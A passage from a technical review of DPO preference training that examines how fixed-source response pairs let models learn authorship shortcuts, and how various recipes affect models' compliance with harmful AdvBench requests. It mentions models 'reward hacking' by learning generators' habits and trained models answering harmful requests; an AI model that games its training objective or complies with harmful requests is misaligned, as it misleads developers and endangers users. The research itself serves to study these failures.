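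Training can also pass these traits on. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier then told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. They used SFT, so the result does not show how much of an author's style DPO transfers.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how much a single habit reveals about the label. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response has some feature, such as a bulleted list, and 0 if it does not. A simple classifier guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and flips a coin if both or neither have it. Let $P_{10}$ be the probability that only the chosen response has the feature, $P_{01}$ the probability that only the rejected one does, and $P_{11}$ the probability that both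 do. The remaining pairs are ties, so the classifier's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_f=P_{10}+\tfrac12\,(1-P_{10}-P_{01})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{10}-P_{01})$$

The chosen responses use the feature at rate $u_c=P_{10}+P_{11}$, and the rejected ones at rate $u_r=P_{01}+P_{11}$. Subtracting gives $P_{10}-P_{01}=u_c-u_r$. If the difference is negative, the classifier does better by guessing the other way round, so in general

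$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert u_c-u_r\rvert$$

The argument above does not need the assumption in Curci and colleagues' proof that the two generators write independently. The formula therefore holds for any preference dataset, whoever labelled it, if $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the rates among its chosen and rejected responses.

Suppose the chosen generator uses bulleted lists in 90% of its responses and the rejected generator in 20%. If they write independently, only the chosen response has a list in $0.9\times0.8=72\%$ of pairs, and only the rejected one in $0.1\times0.2=2\%$. The other 26% are ties, and the classifier gets half of them right, so its accuracy is $0.72+0.13=0.85$. The formula gives the same result, $\frac12+\frac12(0.9-0.2)$.

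Models have many habits, and combining them makes the source easier to identify. If the generators also use a second, independent feature at rates of 0.9 and 0.2, picking the response with more of the two features is 94% accurate.

A dataset-wide average can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the two generators use lists at rates of 0.9 and 0.2 on mathematics prompts but 0.2 and 0.9 on coding prompts, with equal numbers of each prompt type. Both then use lists 55% of the time overall, and the formula gives 0.5, the value for a useless feature. But the model being trained sees the prompt, so it can learn to prefer lists in mathematics and avoid them in code, with 85% accuracy in each.

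The gap $u_c-u_r$ matters for training as well as for classification. If a policy has a parameter for feature $f$, as the bag-of-words policy has for each word, the average first step changes that parameter in proportion to $u_c-u_r$. Suppose 70% of chosen answers and 50% of rejected answers are correct, a gap of 0.2. The first step would then change the parameter for lists 3.5 times as much as the parameter for correctness. As the preference for lists widens the margins, the weight of each pair shrinks, leaving less gradient for learning about correctness. Real networks do not have one parameter per feature, but they should also learn consistent differences between chosen and rejected answers faster than less consistent ones.

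### When mixing generators helps

When responses come from several generators, the gap between two models becomes an average over pairs, which shrinks if the same generator sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. Suppose a judge compares the two generators above and prefers the one that uses more lists 70% of the time, roughly as often as the reward model in *DCRM* preferred Gemma to Mistral. If the judge ignores lists, the average gap is $0.7\times0.7-0.3\times0.7=0.28$, and the feature's accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.64. If the judge prefers each generator equally often, the accuracy is 0.5, so two generators can be enough to remove the shortcut.

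Adding generators without varying their roles helps only when their habits differ. If ten strong models all use lists at a rate of 0.9, ten weak ones use them at 0.2, and the strong models write every chosen response, lists still identify the chosen response with an accuracy of 0.85. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that pooling will not make length uninformative if better models generally write longer answers. A judge who likes long answers would create the same shortcut even when both responses in a pair come from the same source. The generators must also vary within each kind of prompt, because opposite patterns in mathematics and code can cancel on average while a shortcut remains in each.

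### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset built for the small open model OLMo2-1B-SFT. Many models had written its responses, and a language model had judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single fixed pair of models at a time, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred.

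They first trained six models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the original data raised every model's average score across seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. Training on pairs with a Qwen3-4B response chosen over a Qwen3-0.6B response did worse than the original data for every model, and it lowered three models' averages from where they started, by as much as 3 points.

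They then tried four more generator pairs on four of these models and all five pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT. The table gives the average change in points across seven benchmarks for the four models and four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT.

| Chosen over rejected | Pairs with a longer chosen response | Change, four models | Change, OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool with judge | 55% | +2.5 | +4.80 |
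| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 0.0 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | +0.1 | +0.67 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87% | +0.5 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 48% | +0.5 | −0.88 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 44% | +1.0 | −0.44 |

Training on the fixed pairs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's score by 0.14 points on average, while training on the data designed for it raised the score by 4.80. None of the trained models wrote the chosen or rejected responses in these pairs. The closest case is OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a further-trained version of OLMo2-1B-SFT, which wrote the rejected responses in two of them.

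On the other four models, 17 of the 20 combinations of model and generator pair brought at least a small gain, but only two, both with Mistral 7B, beat the original data. The evidence that generator pairs consistently did worse than the judged pool is therefore clearer than the evidence that they damaged the starting model.

### Signs of a shortcut

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, but it does not explain the poor results. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time, typically by 500 to 700 characters. The two OLMo pairs had almost no length bias, yet one of them had the worst result for OLMo2-1B-SFT and the other had the best for the remaining models. Training also used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-probability by the response's length, which should weaken this shortcut.

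They then looked for style differences in responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A logistic regression used eleven formatting features, such as boxed answers, bold text, numbered lists and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length or content. It reached an AUROC of 83% on one of the OLMo pairs and 100% on another pair, picked to illustrate an extreme case. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. These figures show that a formatting shortcut was available on mathematics prompts. Running the same classifier on the judged data would provide a useful baseline.

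During training, Curci and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It was about 27% higher on fixed pairs than on the original data, but benchmark scores were lower. They interpret this as reward hacking, meaning the model improved on the training objective by learning the generators' habits.

Different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, so the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses differs, though their argument assumes it is the same. A larger or more consistent gap would raise reward accuracy even without a shortcut. So would cleaner labels, because no model can reliably predict a judge's random errors. Easy training pairs and poor benchmark scores together fit a shortcut, but they would also appear together if the fixed pairs covered something easy that the models already knew.

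The learning rate also complicates the comparison. A rate of $10^{-6}$ often caused large drops on fixed pairs, and $10^{-7}$ frequently worked best. The researchers later extended their search to lower rates, but the first experiments and some of the later ones used the same range as for the original data. Lower rates also change the model less, so some results near zero may come from models that barely changed.

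### Gains from more generators

The researchers considered it impractical to list every style feature in a large, varied dataset, so instead of removing these features and retraining, they increased the number of generators without adding a judge. One version combined seven of the models from the earlier pairs. The other used nine models, grouped into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, mathematics and coding, and in each pair the response from the higher-tier model was the preferred one.

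| Model trained | Average of fixed pairs | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators beat the average fixed pair for three of the four models but closed less than half the gap to the original data. Much of the improvement came from the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. For Qwen1.5-4B, the IFEval score rose 9.1 points while the other six scores fell by 0.9 on average. Because IFEval was one of the benchmarks used to rank the generators, the new pairs may simply have contained better examples of following instructions.

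These pools also left much of the shortcut in place. In the seven-generator version, three models wrote only chosen responses and four wrote only rejected ones, so the author of any response still determined its label. In the nine-generator version, the middle tier wrote both kinds, but knowing which two models wrote a pair was still enough to identify the chosen response every time. To use the shortcut, the model would have to learn nine sets of habits instead of two. The modest gains are therefore consistent with the shortcut explanation, but they are not a strong test of it.

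Mistral 7B was a middle-tier generator, so it trained partly on its own outputs, which were the chosen response in about one ninth of pairs and the rejected response in another ninth. It was also the only model that did no better with nine generators than with the average fixed pair, but a difference of 0.08 points is weak evidence that its own outputs were the reason.

### Learning from the difference between weak responses

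The case for fixed-source pairs rests on the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, which holds that a model can improve by training on two weak responses if the chosen one is better than the rejected one in some informative way. This can work even when SFT on the chosen response would make the model worse, because the difference between the responses indicates a direction of improvement, which the model can follow beyond the quality of either response.

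One test used UltraFeedback without any responses from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. SFT on the chosen responses in the remaining pairs lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on those pairs raised it to 64.5.

Another test varied a single style feature, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. When the chosen responses had three and the rejected ones two, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the number to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

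Geng and colleagues present this as evidence that DPO learns from differences, and it is equally good evidence that shortcuts are dangerous. The researchers changed a style feature directly, and a difference of one heading per response was enough to make the model's formatting absurd. The case was extreme because they had built the pairs around that difference and the number of headings predicted every label.

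Their main experiment trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet undergone preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe used responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o judge them. The researchers instead used responses from two small models of one family and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
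| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The relabelled data provide one of the cleanest tests of the shortcut explanation because the two generators stay the same. GPT-4o's label matched the size-based label in 80.5% of pairs, so relabelling reversed about a fifth of them. If the reversals were unrelated to a given feature, the gap between its rates in preferred and rejected responses would shrink to 61% of the original, and a feature that predicted the label with 85% accuracy would drop to 71%. Relabelling made authorship a less reliable guide to the label, but it did not improve the average score for this model and these generators.

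Across 21 datasets built from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, performance rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made the model worse than it was before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

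### What the theory of delta learning assumes

The same paper proves a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier, the student, which learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. The measure of quality is the cosine between a classifier's parameters and the true ones, and a cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy. With $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher, training initially improves the student if

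$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 s>0$$

The first term is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the direction of the student's errors. If the errors are random and the classifier has many parameters, $s$ is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 parameters are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to help the student.

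Real generators are not random in this sense, because two models of one family share training data and methods, and some of their habits may coincide with the student's errors. Curci and colleagues argue that the relevant noise is systematic rather than a matter of occasional wrong labels, which is a fair objection to applying the theorem to language models.

Even with $s=0$, the theorem describes only the early part of training. Each step moves the student's parameters along the difference between the two teachers, which includes both their errors and the useful signal. In the example above, with many parameters and exact gradients, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and then declines. With unlimited training, accuracy would fall to about 57%, below both teachers. The theory uses a simplified loss whose gradient does not weaken as margins grow, so DPO should be less prone to this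 decline. Still, the theory predicts that fixed-source pairs can help at first and do harm later, even when every error is random.

### The model's own output as the chosen response

Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The 8B model had generated its responses by picking the most likely token at each step, so it already assigned them high probability when training began.

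| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| DPO, own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over own | 63.2 |
| SFT on own responses | 62.7 |

Training raised the score by only 0.4 points with the original labels, but lowered it by 0.7 when the labels were reversed. Authorship predicts the label perfectly in both cases, so the shortcut is equally strong, and the difference in results depended on which model the labels favoured. This experiment does not establish whether the model learned better reasoning or only became less like the smaller model.

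In a similar case, *Decomposing the Delta* trained the reasoning model Nemotron-8B on six sets of fixed-source pairs. s1-3B wrote all the rejected responses, and progressively better models, including Nemotron-8B itself, wrote the chosen ones. As the models writing the chosen responses improved, scores on science and coding rose steadily, while scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed. A judge also rated how logically each step followed from the last on a five-point scale, and the chosen responses' average lead over the rejected ones grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points.

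### Fixed-source pairs in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes delta learning in a full training pipeline. For the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. On a development version of the 7B model, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. Competition mathematics and coding improved most, with the AIME 2025 score rising from 58.8 to 66.3. Instruction following fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

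The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning. In single runs, the model scored 74.1 with all three stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) and 71.9 without DPO. The developers did not compare fixed pairs with a judged pool for these models, because there were too few open reasoning models to fill one. For the non-reasoning version, they combined size-labelled pairs with judged ones and found that the combination worked better than either alone.

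*Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) gives more detail on that combination. Alongside the size-labelled pairs, the developers used pairs in which the rejected response was the worst one to each prompt, and they made sure that the judged pool included weak models. The paper also lists side effects that academic work had not studied, including problems caused by length bias and responses that named the model as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. A wrong name is about the clearest sign of its source that a response can contain. For the reasoning data, the developers had filtered the chosen responses for mentions of other AI developers, which removes such explicit signs but not differences in wording or format.

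### What reasoning models learn from the pairs

Some results from reasoning models raise doubts about what a gain on fixed-source pairs means. In *Decomposing the Delta*, DPO on pairs that favoured s1-7B responses over s1-3B responses improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on verifier-labelled pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B responses made the model worse. The similar DPO gains support delta learning, since the s1 pairs came from two weak generators and used no verifier.

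The researchers then used same-source pairs to test how much correctness mattered. Nemotron-4B wrote both responses to 3,500 problems, and they trained Nemotron-8B on every combination of right and wrong answers. The model's mathematics score was about 71.1 before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones raised the score. A higher score after DPO is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the preference in the labels. The researchers conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer, but preferring wrong answers should often have meant preferring worse reasoning too. Part of the gain may come from the training itself, and a run with random labels could measure how much.

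Another experiment kept the two generators fixed and selected pairs by the size of the quality gap. On hard mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps scored within 0.65 points of training on all 16,500, so many pairs were redundant. But the generator's identity predicts the label equally well in the subset and the full dataset, so the redundant pairs could have repeated information about quality or about the generators' characteristic patterns.

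Model size is also an imperfect guide to quality. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size-based labels with correct answers. In most pairs both responses were wrong, and in only 18% to 24% was one right and the other wrong. In that subset, the labels favored the correct response 85% to 89% of the time on tasks that involved using tools, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer responses from ZeroSearch 7B over those from ZeroSearch 3B, a model in the same family, lowered its score on the question-answering test MuSiQue by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in ways unrelated to what Qwen3-8B needed.

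### Rejected responses from smaller models

In the coding experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, GPT-4o generated every chosen response, and every rejected response failed at least one test. The students were Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 72B, which went through SFT on other GPT-4o answers and then DPO. In all 18 configurations, rejected responses from smaller models worked better than the student's own, whether the student's were generated before or after SFT.

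The researchers varied the mix of rejected responses from the 14B student and a 1B Llama model. The coding score rose from 59.7% with only the student's responses to 63.3% with only Llama's. No mixture scored higher than Llama's responses alone, so the results give no sign that a greater variety of sources helps by itself. However, GPT-4o wrote all the chosen responses, so in every mixture a response's source still revealed whether it was chosen or rejected.

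Other versions made the chosen and rejected responses trivially easy to tell apart. Replacing the rejected responses with gibberish of the same length gave almost the same results as SFT on the chosen responses for the 14B, 32B and 72B students, and somewhat better results for the 7B student. A perfect shortcut was therefore not harmful in itself, but it mostly seems to have made the comparison uninformative, so the model could learn only from the chosen responses.

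The researchers reassigned real rejected responses to the wrong prompts, and these responses still beat gibberish at every student size, by 1.28 points for the 7B student. They kept an advantage even when their tokens were shuffled, and it reached 0.73 points for the 14B student. Sun and colleagues found that shuffled words are also enough to identify most authors. Some features that depend on the source and not on the prompt can therefore be useful to learn, perhaps because avoiding a weak model's vocabulary also leads to better code.

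The study also varied likelihood while holding quality nearly constant, unlike the experiments on Baichuan2 and UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the researchers selected responses from eight candidates by the same generator that passed the same share of tests and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. For every generator, rejected responses that were less likely under the 14B student's reference model gave better results than more likely ones. With a 1.5B generator, the score was 63.1% with the less likely responses and 61.9% with the more likely ones. This goes against the advice to reject text that the model is likely to write, at least for wrong code paired with a strong teacher's answers.

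### Why the results differ

The results conflict most sharply for two models from the same family. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on their five fixed pairs. Both groups also trained their model on the judged data designed for it. The table shows changes in points on the tests used in both studies, although the test settings may differ.

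| Benchmark | 7B, fixed pair | 7B, judged data | 1B, average of fixed pairs | 1B, judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.0 | +5.8 | −0.3 | +7.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +7.7 | +7.4 | +0.3 | +4.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +4.7 | +5.0 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| GSM8K | +7.1 | +9.6 | +0.5 | +6.3 |

Possible explanations for the conflicting results include the size of the student, the choice of generators and the training settings. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked so well, and several of their students had already been through preference training, which may have left less to gain. The choice of benchmarks alone does not explain the conflict. An AI judge could reward style on AlpacaEval 2, but Tülu-3-8B-SFT still gained more than 4 points on average without that test.

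It is well established that fixed-source pairs reveal which model wrote each response, and the experiment with headings shows that DPO can greatly exaggerate a consistent difference in style. But the success of Tülu and Olmo 3 shows that a model can still learn something useful when the source perfectly predicts the label. The relabelling experiment is the most direct comparison, and it favours delta learning, though it covers only one student and one pair of generators. More varied data do not always work better, since Wang and colleagues found that multi-model pairs encouraged shortcuts in safety training.

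Repeating the relabelling with the generators that failed for OLMo2-1B-SFT would test whether predictable authorship caused the failure. It probably did if a judge's labels on the same responses restored most of the missing 4.94 points. Otherwise, the responses themselves would be a more likely cause. Having another model rewrite both responses in one style would be a less reliable test, because classifiers could still identify the original author of a paraphrase more than 90% of the time.

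## Safety training with self-written, mixed and stronger-model pairs

A source shortcut could do the most harm in safety training, because a model can pick up another model's style without learning which requests to decline. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over their own complied with far more harmful requests than models trained only on their own answers. The gap appeared in all six models they trained. However, their training recipes differed in more than who wrote the answers.

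### Seven recipes for the same prompts

The six models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained on each set for three epochs at $\beta=0.1$.

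To measure safety, they gave the trained models the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The table shows one model from each family and its attack success rate, the share of requests it answered harmfully.

| Chosen | Rejected | Who decides the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
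| Human-preferred answer from the dataset | Own | Authorship | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Own | Authorship | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Larger model of the same family | Own | Authorship | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Dataset | Dataset | People | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Pool of the six models | Same pool | Reward model | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Pool of eleven models, GPT-4o included | Same pool | Reward model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
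| Own | Own | Reward model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

For all six models, every recipe that chose the preferred answer by who wrote it did worse than every recipe in which people or a reward model compared the answers, and pairs written entirely by the model being trained did best. With 100 requests, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 is two or three answers, so the order within each group is less certain than the gap between the groups. Wang and colleagues saw the same overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF.

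The full table of safety results has no row for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst recipes removed safety that the models had after SFT or just failed to add any.

On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the recipes' average scores differed by at most 2 points for any model, but larger differences on individual benchmarks offset each other. Training Mistral-7B-v0.3 to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own gave scores of 37 on the knowledge test MMLU and 50 on TruthfulQA, while training it on the human-labelled pairs gave 47 and 39.

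### What linear separability measures

Wang and colleagues attribute the unsafe results to superficial cues. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell quickly to a very low value, but the model still answered harmful requests. To see how easily the two columns could be told apart, the researchers trained a linear classifier on them. Such a classifier represents each response as a list of numbers $v$ and estimates the probability that the response is a chosen one as

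$$p=\sigma(w\cdot v+b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average of $-\log p$ over chosen responses and $-\log(1-p)$ over rejected ones. A classifier that always outputs $p = 0.5$ has a loss of 0.693, and one that perfectly separates chosen from rejected responses has a loss near zero.

On the GPT-4o pairs, the classifier scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. The scores overlapped much more when the model had written both sides. Wang and colleagues plotted attack success against classifier loss for six recipes on six models and found that attack success was lowest at moderate separability. They suggest that highly separable pairs make the label too easy to predict from style, while pairs that are hard to separate provide too little information about safety.

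A low classifier loss does not prove that the pairs contain a shortcut. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one gave harmful help, a linear classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and the model would be learning what the developer wanted. The feature-accuracy formula from the previous section has the same limitation, since it applies to refusing as well as to bulleted lists. In coding, rejected responses made of gibberish were trivial to separate from the chosen ones, and training on these pairs left models about as good as SFT did.

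High overlap doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The classifier reads one response at a time, whereas DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen answer is always 20 words longer than the rejected one, but answers range from 50 to 500 words depending on the question. A classifier that sees only one answer's length will do little better than guessing, even though comparing the two lengths would always identify the chosen answer. DPO could learn from these pairs to prefer longer answers, while the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers would overlap almost completely.

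The plot is also weaker evidence than 36 independent points would be, because the recipe largely determines how separable the data are. The curve may mostly show that some recipes produce safer models than others, whatever the reason.

### Three controls that failed

If the model learns a superficial cue, removing the cue should make it safer. Wang and colleagues tested this with three candidate cues, on pairs that ranked the dataset's preferred answer above the model's own. The baseline attack success rate was 0.51, which matches their result for Llama-2-7B.

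| Change to the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Average length of chosen and rejected responses matched | 0.49 |
| Formatting artefacts removed | 0.60 |
| Only pairs with equal relevance scores kept | 0.53 |

Length had seemed a plausible cause because the models' own answers to the safety prompts were much longer than the dataset's. The models also sometimes left formatting artefacts in their answers, including list symbols, speaker labels and markers for missing input. To measure relevance, GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt on a five-point scale. None of the changes helped much, and the rise to 0.60 after cleaning may be partly chance.

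Wang and colleagues conclude that subtler features are responsible. This is possible, because Sun and colleagues' classifiers could still identify most authors after paraphrasing or shuffling had removed the obvious clues. A model could therefore still use authorship as a shortcut despite the controls. But the controls would also have failed if the harm came from something other than a shortcut, so their failure doesn't favour the shortcut explanation over others.

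### The reward model as a rival explanation

The safest recipe differs from the GPT-4o recipe both in who wrote the chosen responses and in using a reward model to rank the answers. The GPT-4o recipe labels answers by who wrote them, so no one checks whether the rejected answer is worse. After SFT on safety data, the model's own answer to a harmful prompt may well be a refusal, in which case DPO makes that refusal less likely.

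To see how much this could matter, suppose the model refuses each harmful prompt 70% of the time and GPT-4o refuses 95% of the time. For the other recipe, suppose the model answers each prompt five times and a judge that always prefers refusals picks the best and worst answers.

| | GPT-4o over own | Own best over own worst |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses that refuse | 95% | 99.8% |
| Rejected responses that refuse | 70% | 17% |
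| Difference in refusal rate | 25 points | 83 points |
| Accuracy of guessing the label from authorship | 100% | 50% |

The judged pairs give a much stronger training signal about refusing and remove the authorship cue. Training on them also lowers the probability of a refusal in only 17% of cases, instead of 70%. Any of these differences could explain better safety after training.

Comparing the first and fourth rows of Wang and colleagues' results comes closer to isolating a single change, because both recipes take their chosen responses from the dataset. The fourth also takes its rejected responses from the dataset, while the first uses the model's own. Using the model's own rejected responses raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 points in all six models. But it also meant that who wrote a response predicted whether it was chosen or rejected, and that no human had judged the rejected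 response to be worse.

The human-labelled recipe fits the shortcut account better than its name suggests, because people ranked the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF but did not write them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the pairs it uses from this dataset as written by Alpaca-7B. If Wang and colleagues' pairs also came from Alpaca-7B, both responses in each pair had the same author, so the model being trained could not infer the label from authorship.

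Zhang and colleagues also nearly repeated the comparison between human-labelled pairs and a model's own. They sampled 50 responses to each of 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts from the model being trained. A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harm. The preferred response had to be safe and, ideally, helpful. If any responses were unsafe, the most harmful one was used as the rejected response. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that the models answered harmfully.

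| Model | Human-labelled pairs | Own pairs | Human-labelled pairs, after further SFT | Own pairs, after further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.06% | 0.19% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

Alpaca and Vicuna were safer after training on self-written pairs, while Mistral was almost perfectly safe either way. After further SFT on ordinary instructions, the advantage of self-written pairs was only 2 to 4 points. That SFT made all three models less safe, whichever pairs they had trained on, and Mistral, which had been the safest, then answered more than 70% of the requests harmfully.

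In the Alpaca experiment, the trained model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, so the human-labelled pairs came from a closely related model and both recipes used similar text. The main difference was that two models picked from 50 answers, whereas people had ranked an existing pair, and the harmful share still fell by 8 points. Better selection could therefore explain some of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for self-written pairs. It is less likely to explain the much larger gap between the judged recipes and those labelled by authorship.

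### Two measures of attack success

Wang and colleagues also report a keyword-based rate, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of standard refusals. It often differs from the GPT-4o rate. After training on human-labelled pairs, for example, Mistral-7B-v0.1 had an attack success rate of 0.04 by GPT-4o's judgment and 0.90 by keyword matching.

By the keyword measure, pairs from the pool of eleven models gave the lowest rate for five of the six models and tied with own pairs for the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-2-7B, the keyword rate was 0.66 after training on own pairs and 0.64 after training on pairs whose chosen responses were written by GPT-4o, but the rates as judged by GPT-4o were 0.10 and 0.53.

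An example from the paper suggests why. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the Llama-2 model trained on its own pairs replied that the instruction was not appropriate for the platform. GPT-4o gave this reply the safest score, but a list of stock refusal phrases can easily miss such wording. The model trained on the larger pool began with "Sorry, but I can't", as many commercial chatbots do. The keyword rate therefore partly measures how closely a model's refusals resemble those of other chatbots.

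GPT-4o's scores also have a weakness, because the judge evidently penalised willingness to comply even when the answer had little practical use. In the same example, three of the models received a 5 for describing what such a script should do, without writing any code. The recipes labelled by authorship did worst on both measures when averaged over the six models, so that finding is fairly secure. Whether own pairs rank above the eleven-model pool depends on the measure.

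### Other attempts to train refusals

Bilibili, a Chinese video company, compared two kinds of chosen response for its small model Index-1.9B. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first paired a refusal written by a person with the model's own answer as the rejected response. They then used a system prompt to make the model write the refusal itself. Training on the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals did not, though the report gives no figures.

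Li and colleagues blame the low likelihood of the human refusals under the model. Zhang and colleagues showed how large such a difference in likelihood can be. For Llama-3-8B, a fixed refusal had an average loss of 6.74 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.001. Safety answers that discussed the particular request had a loss of 1.23, or a probability of about 0.29. The gradient on the output layer was eight times as large for the fixed refusal. These were SFT gradients on a batch of four prompts, but DPO pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response in the same way.

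Both recipes that preferred external responses over the model's own failed, but Index-1.9B refused too much and Wang and colleagues' models refused too little. A shortcut could produce either result, depending on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones. If every chosen response is a refusal, refusing everything may be the easiest pattern to learn. If the chosen responses are a stronger model's answers and many rejected ones are already refusals, the easiest pattern may be a difference in style.

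Training on pairs the model wrote itself doesn't guarantee success, and it sharply lowered refusal rates in the refusal-training experiment of *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model complying with harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing dataset, one used the model's own pairs, and one used about 28,400 third-party pairs. None of them changed the model's compliance. According to the report, training accuracy and margin can look perfect while behaviour stays the same. So a fast-falling loss, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of source shortcuts, may also appear when training has little effect on behaviour.

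### An experiment to separate suppression from shortcuts

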